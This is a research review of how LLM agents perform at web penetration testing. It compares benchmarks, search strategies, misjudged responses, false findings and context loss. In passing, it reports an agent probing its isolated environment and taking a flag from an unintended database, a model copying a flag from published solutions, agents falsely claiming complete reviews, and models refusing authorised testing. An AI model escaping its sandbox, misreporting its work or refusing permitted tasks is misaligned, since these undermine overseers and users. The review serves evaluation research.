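The agents did better on flaws that break a rule most applications share. Their success rate was about 11 percentage points higher on flaws that involve tying a record to its rightful user than on other flaws. An agent can safely guess that, on almost any site, customers shouldn't be able to read each other's orders. The success rate was about 12 points lower for workflow flaws, and no agent found any of the flaws that depended on the meaning of some piece of context.

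Access to the source code raised the average success rate from 11% to 18%, a modest improvement given that the source shows exactly what the application does. It doesn't necessarily show what the owner wanted, and a check omitted by mistake looks the same as one that nobody thought necessary.

These rates probably understate what the agents could find, because the monitor counts only one flaw per application. GPT-5.4 got no credit for the four defects it reported on the code-hosting platform. The study also has no score for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model Yang and colleagues tried. They gave it twenty attempts at ten of the unsolved flaws, and it refused all of them on policy grounds.

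### Results by vulnerability class

Three other studies report results by class for all 104 XBOW challenges. David and Gervais tested their own system with GPT-5. In *AWE*, Jaswal and Baghel (2026) built a system with a separate procedure for each kind of injection and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) used Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, without security-specific additions and averaged the results of two runs. In the table below, template injection means that the server treats a visitor's text as part of the code that builds the page, and command injection means that it runs the text as a system command.

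| Vulnerability class | Challenges | David and Gervais, GPT-5 | Jaswal and Baghel, Claude Sonnet 4 | Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5 | Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Database injection | 6 | 83% | 100% | 75% | 92% |
| Template injection | 13 | 85% | 54% | 50% | 92% |
| Command injection | 11 (8 in David and Gervais) | 75% | 45% | 68% | 100% |
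| Cross-site scripting | 23 | 57% | 87% | 72% | 96% |
| Blind database injection | 3 | 0% | 67% | – | – |
| Business logic | 7 | – | – | 79% | 86% |

The studies agree that ordinary database injection is easy for agents, and the two that report on server-side request forgery found that easy too. They agree on little else. With the same model, GPT-5, template injection is among the classes agents exploit most successfully in one study and least successfully in another. David and Gervais report solving 83% of 29 broken access control challenges, but only one of three broken authentication challenges.

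Some of the disagreement comes from labelling, because one XBOW challenge can belong to several classes. Jaswal and Baghel credit David and Gervais's system with solving one of three blind injection challenges, while David and Gervais report none. In a class that small, one success changes the rate by 33 percentage points. The scaffold also affects results. Jaswal and Baghel's system has a browser and a procedure designed for cross-site scripting, and it beat a stronger model on that class while solving far fewer challenges overall (52% against 77%).

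Codex's 79% success rate on business-logic challenges is surprising, because Bouchari and colleagues saw consistent failure with the same model and benchmark. The rate represents 11 successes in 14 attempts, over seven challenges and two runs. Bouchari and colleagues' sample contained three business-logic challenges. If their agents failed all three, and those three are among the seven, then perfect results on the other four would account for only eight successes, so Codex must have succeeded at least three times on the three that the other agents failed. Differences in labels, scaffolds or repairs to the benchmark could explain this, but the published figures don't show which. Whatever the explanation, the claim that agents consistently miss business-logic flaws is too strong for XBOW.

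GPT-5.5 scores at least 86% in every class for which the table gives a figure, so XBOW scores no longer differ much between classes. The gap between that 86% and the best agent's 23% on real applications is more informative, even though the two figures come from different models. An XBOW application is a small program written around a flaw, so most of what an agent sees in it is relevant. A real application has hundreds of functions that work as intended, and nothing marks the faulty one. David and Gervais also note that XBOW's challenge descriptions sometimes contain hints.

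### Recall of patterns or inference without a specification

These results have two possible explanations. Agents may recognise flaws by recalling known examples, and fail on business logic because no example matches. Or they may be able to reason about what an application ought to do, but lack a description of its intended behaviour. A written specification would help if the second explanation is right, but would do little if the first is.

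Yang and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps the agent. For 20 of their 132 flaws, they restored the names and versions of the software without revealing the flaw. The success rate rose from 21% to 41%. In 31% of these attempts, the agent explicitly drew on prior knowledge of the product, and in 24% it drew on knowledge of the product's past vulnerabilities in particular. With one application, Copyparty, successes rose from two in twelve to all twelve.

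Agents were also sometimes misled by what they remembered. When Kimi K2.6 recognised the code-hosting platform, it spent the attempt on old vulnerabilities unrelated to the flaw. Of the 240 pairs of attempts, 64 changed from failure to success when the name was restored, and 17 changed from success to failure. Because each pair compares single attempts, chance could explain some of the 17 losses, but it could hardly explain why gains outnumber losses by almost four to one.

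An agent that knows a product's name recalls its manual as well as its history of flaws. The manual explains what each role may do and how the functions are meant to fit together, which is the specification that the agent otherwise lacks. The doubling is therefore not proof that agents memorise instead of reasoning. The failure counts also suggest that agents use this knowledge of the rules. Once they knew the product, only 7 of their 142 failures were failures to infer the rule, though that number may be too low because Yang and colleagues assigned poorly documented failures to a different category. A human tester who recognised the software would also benefit from knowing both its past flaws and its intended behaviour.

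The agents also succeeded in 231 of 1,584 attempts on disguised applications, which had their names removed. When they tried to guess the product, they were usually wrong, so some of that success must come from working out the application's rule during the attempt.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, rewrote 16 Python challenges from other areas of security so that the code looked different but worked the same way. Models coped well with new names for functions and variables. The success rate was 64% when four kinds of irrelevant code and comments appeared together, and 28% with a tool that encrypts text and compresses the program. The models' success with new names counts against simple recall, since a model that depended on familiar names would have failed. The lower scores are harder to interpret, because disguised code also takes more work to read.

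*Reveree* (2026), which covers agents that analyse compiled programs, reports that renaming challenges or paraphrasing their descriptions lowered success by 8 to 30 percentage points on one public benchmark, counting only challenges that each model had solved before. Some of that drop would probably have occurred without the changes, because results vary between runs. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5 twice on XBOW, changing only the flags. It solved 70 challenges each time, but the second run failed on 11 (16%) of those solved in the first. Run-to-run variation could therefore explain a fall of 8 points, but a fall of 30 probably reflects some reliance on familiar wording.

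Agents seem to find technical flaws largely by recalling general patterns, which still help when the software's name is changed. For business logic, the evidence is consistent with agents inferring rules poorly but doing much better when the model already knows the product. A better test would independently vary the software's name and whether agents receive a written statement of its rules. If agents facing disguised software did as well with the rules as they now do with the name, the missing specification would explain most of the gap between named and disguised software. If the rules made little difference, memory of past flaws would be the better explanation.

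Newly written applications with unusual rules would be another check. In the invented shop, customers could keep their points after a refund under one version's terms and lose them under another's. An agent that reasons from the rules should report a flaw only in the second version, whereas one that relies on what shops usually do would report a flaw in both.

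## Choosing where to look

An agent can recognise a flaw only on a page it has opened, and most targets have more pages, folders and services than it can examine in one attempt. Before it has a firm lead, the agent has to decide which parts to examine, in what order and how thoroughly. The places it considers make up its search space. The agent can fail because it divides its effort badly within that space or because the flaw lies outside it.

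Most benchmarks hardly test an agent's choice of where to look. Conde, Mendes and colleagues argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) that flag-based challenges only weakly reflect real penetration testing, where an agent faces a noisy target and must decide where to focus. Five of the six authors work for Ethiack, a security company. When a challenge is one small site with one flaw, its designers have already narrowed down most of where the agent could look.

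### A whole domain instead of one site

In their broad-scope test, Wiz Research and Irregular did not assign agents one challenge at a time but asked them to look for flaws anywhere on the domain that hosted all ten. Flags still marked each success. A run often found several flags, but the agents solved fewer challenges than when they were assigned them individually. Each success also cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still only one to ten dollars.

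The flaws were the same in both tests, so the drop in performance must come from the search or from the difficulty of a longer run. Wiz Research and Irregular attribute it to the search. The agents jumped between sites, tested for superficial problems and were less likely to examine a promising lead in depth, whereas the human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared.

Some of the extra cost was unavoidable. The domain included the tenth challenge, which no agent ever solved, so anything spent on it raised the cost per success. If an agent spent equally on ten sites and solved nine, this alone would raise the cost per success by a factor of 10/9, or 11%, which is far less than the observed increase. The published figure could also understate the loss if the broad runs found mainly the cheap flags, because the fair comparison would then be with the cost of those challenges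 alone.

Repeated runs can make up for some haphazard searching. Conde and colleagues recommend pooling the distinct flaws from several runs, because different runs may explore different paths. If one run finds flaw i with probability pᵢ, and runs are independent, the expected number of distinct flaws after k runs is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all the flaws. For example, on a site with ten flaws, an agent that finds the same three every time and an agent that finds each flaw with probability 0.3 both average three per run. After five runs, the first agent has still found only three, while the second has found about 8.3 on average. But pooling doesn't help find a flaw in a place the agent never considers, because its pᵢ is zero.

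### An open folder and a public code history

Two of the ten challenges show how an agent can miss a flaw by never looking in the right place. The first was based on an incident at a large domain registrar, which had left a folder of files open to the internet. Testers usually find such a folder with standard programs that request thousands of common folder names from a list. Wiz Research and Irregular say an experienced person would find it quickly.

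The agents had standard security tools but wrote their own scripts and word lists instead. One of the three challenges that they solved in some runs but not others required guessing a folder's name, which was a very ordinary word. When an agent's list lacked that word, the agent moved on to testing for injection flaws and analysing the site's cryptography, and failed. The models evidently knew the word, since they used it in the successful runs. The other runs failed because the agents improvised a list when a better one was available.

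Finding nothing with an incomplete list of places to look is also weak evidence that nothing is there. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which concerns investigations of cloud systems, cites research in which agents treated the lack of an immediate match as proof of absence. Agents can also leave gaps when they are given the full list. In an experiment the paper cites, agents told to review a given set of files failed to read the whole set in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap, so the user would not have known about it in about 55% of all runs.

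The second challenge was the only one that no agent solved in any run. The credentials for the target site were in the public history of several code repositories. A repository keeps earlier versions of its files, so a password can remain readable after a developer deletes it from the current version. The agents attacked the site directly and never checked this history.

Wiz Research and Irregular attribute both results to limited creativity, but the problems are different. In the first, the agents tried the right kind of search but did it badly, while in the second they never considered the right kind of source. The second failure may be partly obedience, because the task told the agents to find a vulnerability in the website, and an authorised tester has good reason to stay within the agreed scope.

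Another run in the same experiment makes obedience a less convincing explanation. After running out of ideas for attacking a site, an agent began to explore the isolated environment it was running in. It found a database that the researchers had left reachable by mistake and submitted the flag stored there. This was a much larger departure from its instructions than reading public code would have been. Agents do sometimes widen their search, though not necessarily in a useful direction.

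### An incident investigation

Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real investigation that began with an alert at a Wiz customer. A Linux cloud server appeared to be sending requests to an AI service, but the requests were labeled as coming from a Mac. The investigators wanted to know how an intruder had got in. The server's public address showed only a blank "not found" page.

In a test that Irregular and Wiz both reported, an agent was given a few directories that an initial search, using a list of about 60,000 paths, had found on the server. Irregular's version of the report gives three directories, and Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* gives about five. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, testing those directories for server-side request forgery and several other sophisticated flaws, but it exploited nothing.

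A person then succeeded in about five minutes by running a new search with a list of 350,000 paths. The search found the management page of a program that passes messages between applications. The page was open to the internet and still used its default password. The messages contained cloud credentials, which the intruder had read and then used from a Mac.

The agent searched more deeply than the person but covered a much smaller area. Widening the search would have taken little time, since a program can try a whole list of paths in one tool call. Even five minutes of wider searching would have been only about 8% of the hour the agent spent.

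This is a single case, and the comparison favours the human investigator, who had watched the agent fail and so had good reason to look elsewhere. The five minutes exclude the time spent watching. The investigator also used a list almost six times as long, although only the agent started from somebody else's partial results. The times therefore don't establish a general ratio of human to machine speed. The case is better evidence about the agent's strategy, because the agent also had an hour of its own failures to learn from.

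Failed tests should lower the agent's estimate of the probability that the way in lies within the given directories. Let p be the initial probability that it does, and d the probability that the tests so far would have found it if it were there. After those tests fail, the probability that it lies there is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). If p is 0.8 and d is 0.9, the result is about 29%, and the agent should look elsewhere. If p is 0.99 and d is still 0.9, the result is about 91%, and staying is reasonable. An agent may stay because it assumed at the start that the list was practically complete, or because it never revised its estimate.

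### Obvious entrances and repeated probes

Earlier agents also tended to concentrate on one part of a site. Zhu and colleagues observed in 2025 that GPT-4o agents focused excessively on the login form, the main entrance to an application's other functions. This worked when the form had an easy flaw. In a payroll application, for example, an agent got in through the login form although the publicly described flaw was on another page. When the form was secure, the agents often neglected the rest of the site. They also wasted steps analysing the grading server, which was off limits under the rules.

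These observations are now out of date. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the first version of the same benchmark, using 34 of its 40 tasks. Weaknesses in that version's grading may have inflated the score, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 13% or 25%.

According to Help Net Security, the researchers who reviewed 111 studies concluded that agents choose targets poorly during reconnaissance and repeat probes they have already run. The article gives no frequency for either problem.

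Agents may be repeating themselves less. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran an autonomous version of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8 on three practice machines. In 17 runs, the agent never repeated a discovery task with the same objective. Some runs included a record of the areas already examined, but it brought no clear benefit because there was no repetition to prevent. An older version running on the open model Kimi K2.5 repeated itself in one of the three failed runs they reviewed.

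An agent can search poorly without repeating itself. Lovelace and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5 on a longer target, and all three runs failed. Each run had 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all listing or testing, and in two runs the agent never attempted exploitation. It returned to the same two services 20 to 25 times per run, always with a new objective, dividing the same area into ever smaller parts. Three exploratory runs on a whole machine can't show how common this is in web challenges. The scaffold may also have encouraged it by letting the model propose only one new task at a time.

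### What could explain the poor choices

Wiz Research and Irregular suggest that agents "over-trust their prompt". That would mean an agent treats the places named in its instructions as the whole search space. If so, the same agent should search more widely when it receives no partial results, or when the prompt warns that the list is incomplete. The incident fits this explanation well, as does AutoGPT's better score on real flaws when it had no description to follow, although the other agents generally did better with one. The explanation is less clear for the broad-scope test. Agents that jump around a domain may be taking an instruction to cover everything too literally, or they may be unable to choose where to look.

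Deng and colleagues favour the second possibility. They argue that agents have no running estimate of how difficult each path is, and so can't tell which deserves the next step. This predicts that performance will fall as the number of possible targets grows, and that a ranking will help even if the tools stay the same. To supply one, they had their own system choose the branch n with the highest value of

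U(n) = φ(n) + √2 × √(ln N / Nₙ) − 0.5 × δ(n)

where φ is the branch's estimated promise, δ its estimated difficulty, N the total number of actions so far and Nₙ the number spent on that branch. The middle term favours neglected branches. Suppose that after 40 actions, one branch has a promise of 0.7, a difficulty of 0.6 and 30 actions, while another has a promise of 0.4, a difficulty of 0.5 and two actions. Their values are about 0.90 and 2.07, so the system turns to the second although it looks less promising.

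On 13 practice machines, this system explored an average of 7.8 branches, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT. The two systems also differed in their tools and memory, so the difference can't be attributed to the ranking alone. In a separate test that added one component at a time, the ranking and its search procedure raised the XBOW score from 68% to 77%. The ranking may help because the model can compare leads usefully when the scaffold asks it to. In a pilot study of 50 traces, the model's estimates of the steps remaining were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, but they put the paths in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.71).

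*PentestEval* offers further support. An agent pipeline's success rate more than doubled, to 0.67, when experts' answers replaced its output up to and including the choice of attack. Those answers also corrected the pipeline's information about the target, so better priorities can explain only part of the gain.

A ranking can order only the places an agent has already thought of, so it would not have put the missing word on the list in the open-folder challenge. That failure looks more like a habit of writing new scripts instead of using established tools. If habit is the cause, an instruction to use a standard program and word list should largely remove the failure. Wiz Research and Irregular expect such prompting to help but report no test of it. Agents can plausibly do this work, since Lin and colleagues found that systematic enumeration was one of agents' strengths on a live network.

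*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes close to testing whether agents do better when they systematically list an application's functions from its documentation. It gives agents the same external tools with and without a prescribed method that includes this step. But the method also changes how agents confirm a flaw and manage logins, so a difference in results would not show how much the listing helped.

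The code-history challenge is the hardest to explain. Neither a standard word list nor a ranking of the site's pages would have led the agents to the repositories. The agents may have trusted the prompt too much, which researchers could test by adding a sentence that permits the use of public sources. If agents then searched the code history, the original wording had confined them to the site. If they still attacked only the site, they more likely failed to see that a company's public code could offer a way into its website.

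## Reading responses and judging whether an attempt worked

After an agent chooses a page and sends a request, it has to interpret the response. Its next steps and its final report on whether the attack worked both depend on that interpretation.

### Missed, unused and misread clues

An agent can miss a clue altogether. Suppose the booking site from the invented example returns a 403 error page with a note at the bottom that only trainers may open the requested page. The agent notices the refusal but not the note, so it never looks for a trainer's account.

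An agent can also notice a clue and fail to use it. For example, an agent tries several URLs, gets a 404 for most and a 403 for one, and writes that the forbidden page probably exists. Twenty steps later, it logs in to an account that might have access to the page, but it never requests the page again.

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a response. For example, it might change the order number at the end of a URL, receive a 200 status code, and report that it can read another customer's order, when the page is an error message stating that no such order exists.

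Different errors in judging responses need different remedies. A clearer display might help an agent that overlooks a line of text, but not one that wrote the clue down and then forgot to act on it. An agent that takes a 200 status code as proof that its attempt worked needs a better test of success. Published failure counts rarely separate these three errors. Deng and colleagues, for instance, put misread tool output in the same category as missing knowledge.

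### Three views of the same page

Ren and colleagues tested whether a better view of the page helps agents, as it should if they fail mainly because they can't see the clues. On HackWorld's 36 challenges, they showed each of six models the screen in three formats: a plain screenshot, a screenshot with the accessibility tree (a text outline of the buttons, fields and other elements), and a screenshot divided into marked regions that the model could easily refer to.

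| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and text outline | Marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved, out of 216 runs | 7 | 7 | 6 |

An analysis of variance, which tests for differences between group averages, showed no significant effect of format (p > 0.1). Ren and colleagues conclude that perception is not the main bottleneck.

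The experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. Three of the six models solved nothing in any format, so all the variation comes from the other three. Even if one format had doubled the number of solved challenges from 7 to 14, a simple comparison of the two proportions would have given a p-value of about 0.12. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two formats with seven successes each is about 3.3 percentage points, which is as large as the success rate.

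Low success rates also make perception errors hard to detect, because an agent has to get many other things right to succeed. In a hypothetical example, an agent sees the decisive clue in 80% of runs and does everything else correctly in 4%, so it succeeds in 3.2% of runs. Seeing the clue every time would raise that to 4%, adding fewer than two successes in 216 runs. An agent could therefore miss a fifth of the decisive clues without a clear effect on this experiment's results.

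The same arithmetic gives some support to Ren and colleagues' conclusion. If agents had seen only a fifth of the clues and one format had fixed that, successes would have risen from 7 to about 35, which the test would have detected. So either perception wasn't the main problem or none of the three formats fixed it.

All three formats also show what appears on the screen rather than the server's raw response, including its status code and headers, which an agent working from a command line usually reads. The null result is therefore not evidence about whether agents judge responses better from a page or from raw text.

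### Clues that agents read but did not use

The traces are more informative than the comparison of formats. Ren and colleagues report that agents often found useful clues, such as robots.txt, the file that lists pages search engines should avoid, but did nothing with them. Agents could read pages and tool output but didn't combine the information into a plan.

Notes on individual challenges allow a rough count for two of the models. In the plain-screenshot runs, the notes record an uncorrected error page or failed navigation in 12 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33 annotated failures and 16 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 30. At least six of the notes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also describe it starting tools or running commands without reading or using the output.

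A 404 or a redirect may mean that the address is wrong or the session has lapsed. The agents typically stalled or carried on without checking for either problem. The notes are short and repetitive, and they don't show that correcting the error would have led to the flag. It also isn't always clear from them whether an agent missed an error or saw it and ignored it.

Collecting more evidence through tool calls didn't reliably lead to more solved challenges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged between 4.3 and 5.3 tool calls per run but solved only one or two challenges in each format, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged just over two calls and solved three or four. Ren and colleagues attribute Claude 3.7 Sonnet's better results to picking out key clues and reusing them. Making fewer calls can't alone explain the difference, because the Claude 4 models averaged fewer than one call per run and solved at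 most two challenges.

Some agents misidentified what they had found. They mistook a remote-desktop service that opens in a browser for one that needs a separate program, and then started the program. After such a mistake, an agent can carry out its next steps competently and still make no progress.

In their superficial tests for database injection, the agents did not compare two responses that should differ only if the flaw exists. Without that comparison, an agent can't tell a sign of the flaw from an ordinary error, so it has no good reason to keep testing for the flaw or to stop.

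### Why plausible output passes for proof

Lin and colleagues describe how ARTEMIS, the agent system they built, tried default passwords on a live network, received 200 status codes, and wrongly reported that it had logged in. Each login had failed, and the server had redirected the agent to the login page, which returned a 200 because it loaded normally. A person using a browser would see the login form reappear and know that the password was wrong.

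A 200 is what one would expect after a successful login, but here it was also what followed a failed one. Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the probability that a given sign appears after a success, and φ the probability that it appears after a failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an attempt succeeded, given the sign, is

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Suppose that 5% of default passwords work, and that the server returns a 200 status code after every successful login and 80% of failed ones. The probability that a login with a 200 succeeded is then only about 6%, barely above the initial 5%. If the agent instead sees a page that appears after every successful login but only one in a thousand failed ones, the probability is about 98%. Agents that accept the 200 as evidence of success have checked that a successful login would produce it, but not whether a failed login would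 be just as likely to.

The more attempts an agent makes, the more likely it is to mistake a failure for a success. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of looking like a success, and the attempts are independent, an agent that makes 50 failed attempts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one false success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An agent that stops at the first apparent success will therefore often stop after an attempt that failed.

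### What a flag conceals

When a task has a flag, the agent mostly doesn't have to judge whether its attempt worked. An agent that believes it has broken in but has no flag has a reason to keep working. If it stops anyway, the benchmark records an ordinary failure, and the score doesn't show the false claim. The agents that Wiz Research and Irregular observed had trouble telling meaningful access from noise, and they reported more false and exaggerated findings when they had no clear goal. The two companies give no counts, so their report establishes the direction of this effect but not its size.

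A correct flag doesn't prove that the agent carried out the attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of 1,056 flags that six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had recovered in web and other security challenges. For 72.9% of the flags, the trace contained an executed attack. For another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

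One of the unsupported flags came from a web challenge that is also in HackWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target application, so it looked up the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it. Recall and outside lookup accounted for only 17 unsupported flags, while 151 came from challenges that exposed the flag directly. Those challenges are at fault because an agent can get credit without performing an exploit, but an agent that reads an exposed flag hasn't misjudged anything.

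These percentages depend on language models' judgements of where in each trace the exploit occurred. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 cases without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solutions and 86.7% of the cases labelled as having no demonstrated exploit. This agreement is good, but some labels in the smaller category may be wrong.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

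A live network has no flag, so somebody has to check every report, which exposes false claims. Lin and colleagues' December 2025 comparison used a university network of about 8,000 hosts. Its findings go well beyond web exploitation and include open file shares, mail servers and hardware for managing machines remotely.

The researchers paid each of ten professionals $2,000 and asked them to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for sixteen hours, but only its first ten counted. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models in turn as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work. Three of the existing agent systems given the same task found nothing. Claude Code and the system by David and Gervais refused the task, and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance.

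Participants earned points for the severity and technical difficulty of their findings, with a lower score for flaws that they confirmed but didn't exploit.

| Participant | Rank out of 15 | Findings submitted | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
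| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Ten professionals together | 1 to 13 | 71 | 69 | 97% |

The agents made 10 false claims in 34 submissions (29%), and the professionals made one in 71. These counts leave out rejected duplicates and Codex, whose findings don't appear under its name in the itemised list. Each agent configuration ran only once, and Lin and colleagues say their samples are too small for significance tests, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

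The ranking barely reflects this difference because the scoring formula doesn't penalize false claims. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS outranked five professionals even though four of its eleven findings were false. A client would have had to pay someone to identify the false ones. An agent can also achieve a high share of valid findings by reporting only a few easy ones. CyAgent with GPT-5 reached 80%, but it submitted only five findings, all of low technical difficulty, and came last.

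The list of findings also gives the participant's severity rating beside the researchers' own, which allows a rough check on whether agents exaggerate severity. Agents overrated 6 of their 23 valid findings, while professionals overrated about one in ten and underrated more than they overrated. Five of the six agent overratings came from the two configurations that relied heavily on Claude Sonnet 4, and the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS overrated none. Exaggeration may therefore be specific to particular models rather than common to agents in general.

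ARTEMIS sometimes reported minor findings and missed a serious one on the same machine. Eight of the ten professionals found an unprotected console that gave them control of a Windows computer through a graphical page. ARTEMIS struggled with the page, reported two minor misconfigurations, and moved on. It found the console in some later trials when researchers directed it to the machine, so finding it was not simply beyond its ability.

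Working from text also helped in one case. An old management server used encryption that modern browsers refuse, so the professionals who tried it gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and got in. The best format seems to depend on the task, because ARTEMIS got into this server by working with raw responses but misjudged the failed logins when it relied on them.

### Agents that grade their own work

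In the usual design, the model that chooses an attack also decides whether it worked. If it wrongly treats an HTTP 200 response as a successful login, it will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the result. Its context window also contains its earlier reasoning for why the attack should work.

An agent can repeat an attack and still misjudge whether it worked. ARTEMIS has a triage module that tries to reproduce each finding before submission, yet 6 of the 22 findings from its two versions were false. A server that returns a 200 after one failed login will return it after the next, so repeating the login only reproduces the misleading response. Lin and colleagues say the module greatly reduces noise, but they don't report results without it.

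*ATOBench* (2026) distinguishes continued activity from verification, because an agent may keep probing after its chain of evidence has broken. It compares agents' behaviour in 225 matched pairs of attempts in which misleading responses from the target change what the agent observes but not the underlying security fact.

Adding a second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) uses assumed error rates to calculate the effect for attacks on AI models, where a scorer had counted refusals as successes because they quoted the forbidden text. In 1,000 attempts with 50 real successes, a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures passes 45 successes and 285 failures, so only 14% of its positive verdicts are right. A second judge that errs independently, accepting 85% of successes and 10% of failures, leaves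 about 38 successes and 29 failures. The share of positive verdicts that are right rises to 57%, but the second judge rejects about seven real successes.

If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, it will pass all 285 false successes again. Noumi and colleagues therefore count two differently worded prompts to the same model as one detector. They recommend using a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something the first model can't fake. Bouchari and colleagues added an evaluator to their agent, but it scores actions before they run, so it can't provide evidence about the result.

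*Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably agents judge their own exploits. Agents received the source code and a scanner's list of suspected flaws for 339 small web test cases, 129 of which contained a real flaw. Only 19% of a simple agent loop's claimed successes were correct, compared with 42% for a system that tested several hypotheses. Both figures are averages across three models and two scanners.

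Both figures are lower than the scanners' own precision of 48% and 54%. If the measures are comparable, the agents' judgments made the lists less accurate. But they may not be, because when an agent falsely claims to have exploited a real flaw, the finding could count as correct for the scanner and false for the agent.

Oke and colleagues then had a separate program, rather than the agent, judge whether an attempt worked. This checker plants secrets in the application and checks for an effect, such as whether the agent can produce the contents of a protected file or a login token that the server accepts. The agent can't see the planted values, and the checker reports only whether the agent's evidence matches. Precision is 100% "by construction" because the system reports only what the checker has confirmed, so the figure doesn't show that the model's judgement improved.

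The check also does not help the system find a flaw. On 25 real web applications, the system confirmed exploits for ten when given a public description of the flaw's type and location, but for only four when it had to find the flaw itself. The system had one run per application in each condition.

This effect check recognises eight kinds of effect on the server, so it can't confirm cross-site scripting, which acts in another user's browser. It can also attribute an effect to the wrong flaw if two flaws can produce it, although Oke and colleagues add a further check when the target flaw is known. Noumi and colleagues warn against recording an attempt as a failure when the checker couldn't evaluate it. On that principle, a cross-site scripting claim should be recorded here as unverified rather than false.

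Running an exploit may not settle whether the reported flaw is real. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, each with a demonstration. A further round of automated triage left about half for people to examine, and many of those were false positives even though the researchers had run the demonstrations. One agent learned that an outside application had permission to use two people's accounts and concluded that one person could read the other's data. The application can reach both accounts, so a checker can reject the claim only by knowing what the permission allows.

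## Keeping track of state over many steps

Reading a response correctly helps an agent in a later step only if the agent still has the information and it is still true. In the invented booking site, the agent needed the password from the first step in the second, and the address of the report page in the fourth. Longer attempts can involve hundreds of model calls between a discovery and its use.

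### What an agent has to keep

| Item | What the agent must record with it |
|---|---|
| Login state | which account is signed in, and whether the session is still valid |
| Passwords and tokens | where each came from, whose it is and what it opens |
| Ownership | which account each record belongs to |
| Confirmed facts | the response that confirmed them |
| Failed attempts | the account and conditions under which they failed |

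An item is of little use without the details in the right-hand column. For example, to test whether a shop's customers can read each other's orders, an agent must know whose order it is requesting and which account it is using. If it mixes up the two accounts, it will read its own order and report a flaw that doesn't exist.

An agent also needs to record the conditions under which an attempt failed. If it notes that a page is closed but not that it was signed out at the time, it will not retry the page after getting an account that could open it. Deng and colleagues' PentestGPT v2 therefore reconsiders abandoned branches when it finds a credential that might open them.

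An agent can lose track of state because information has left its context window, because the model doesn't use information that is still there, or because the information is out of date or attached to the wrong account. A larger context window would keep more text available, but it wouldn't make the model use that text, and it would keep expired tokens along with valid ones.

Published failure counts mostly don't distinguish between information that dropped out of the context window and information that the model overlooked. Deng and colleagues attribute 18% of their 200 failed traces to context forgetting and another 12% to multi-step chain failures, in which an agent often loses state between stages, but neither category separates the two cases.

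### How quickly evidence leaves the context

Noumi and colleagues encountered the problem in their own testing platform. The last part of a report contradicted evidence the agent had recorded three phases earlier and described files the agent had never opened. No error message appeared. The agent had worked in one long session, and the early evidence was no longer in its context window. The model couldn't detect the loss because nothing in the remaining text showed that anything was missing.

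They then calculated how soon this should happen. Let W be the size of the window, w₀ the part taken up by fixed instructions, and δ the amount of text that each phase of the work adds. If the scaffold discards the oldest text first, the window holds about

(W − w₀) / δ

phases. Developers measure text in word fragments, which they also call tokens, though these have nothing to do with login tokens. With a window of 200,000 fragments, 12,000 for instructions and 28,000 per phase, the result is 6.7. After ten phases, the agent would have the full record of only six, and after twenty phases it would still have only six.

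Doubling the context window in this example raises the limit to about 14 phases. Replacing each phase's raw output with a 1,500-token summary raises it to about 125. But summaries lose detail, and the loss compounds when an agent keeps summarising its own summaries. If each round preserves 85% of the facts, about 52% of the first batch's facts (0.85⁴) remain by the fifth batch. If a fact must be preserved word for word, Noumi and colleagues recommend storing it outside the conversation and rereading it each time it is needed.

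These predictions come from assumed values, not measurements. A model probably doesn't drop facts at random, since a password is more useful to keep than a page title. But a password with one wrong character is useless. A more dependable conclusion is that if the oldest text is dropped first, the agent loses its earliest findings first, and later steps often depend on these.

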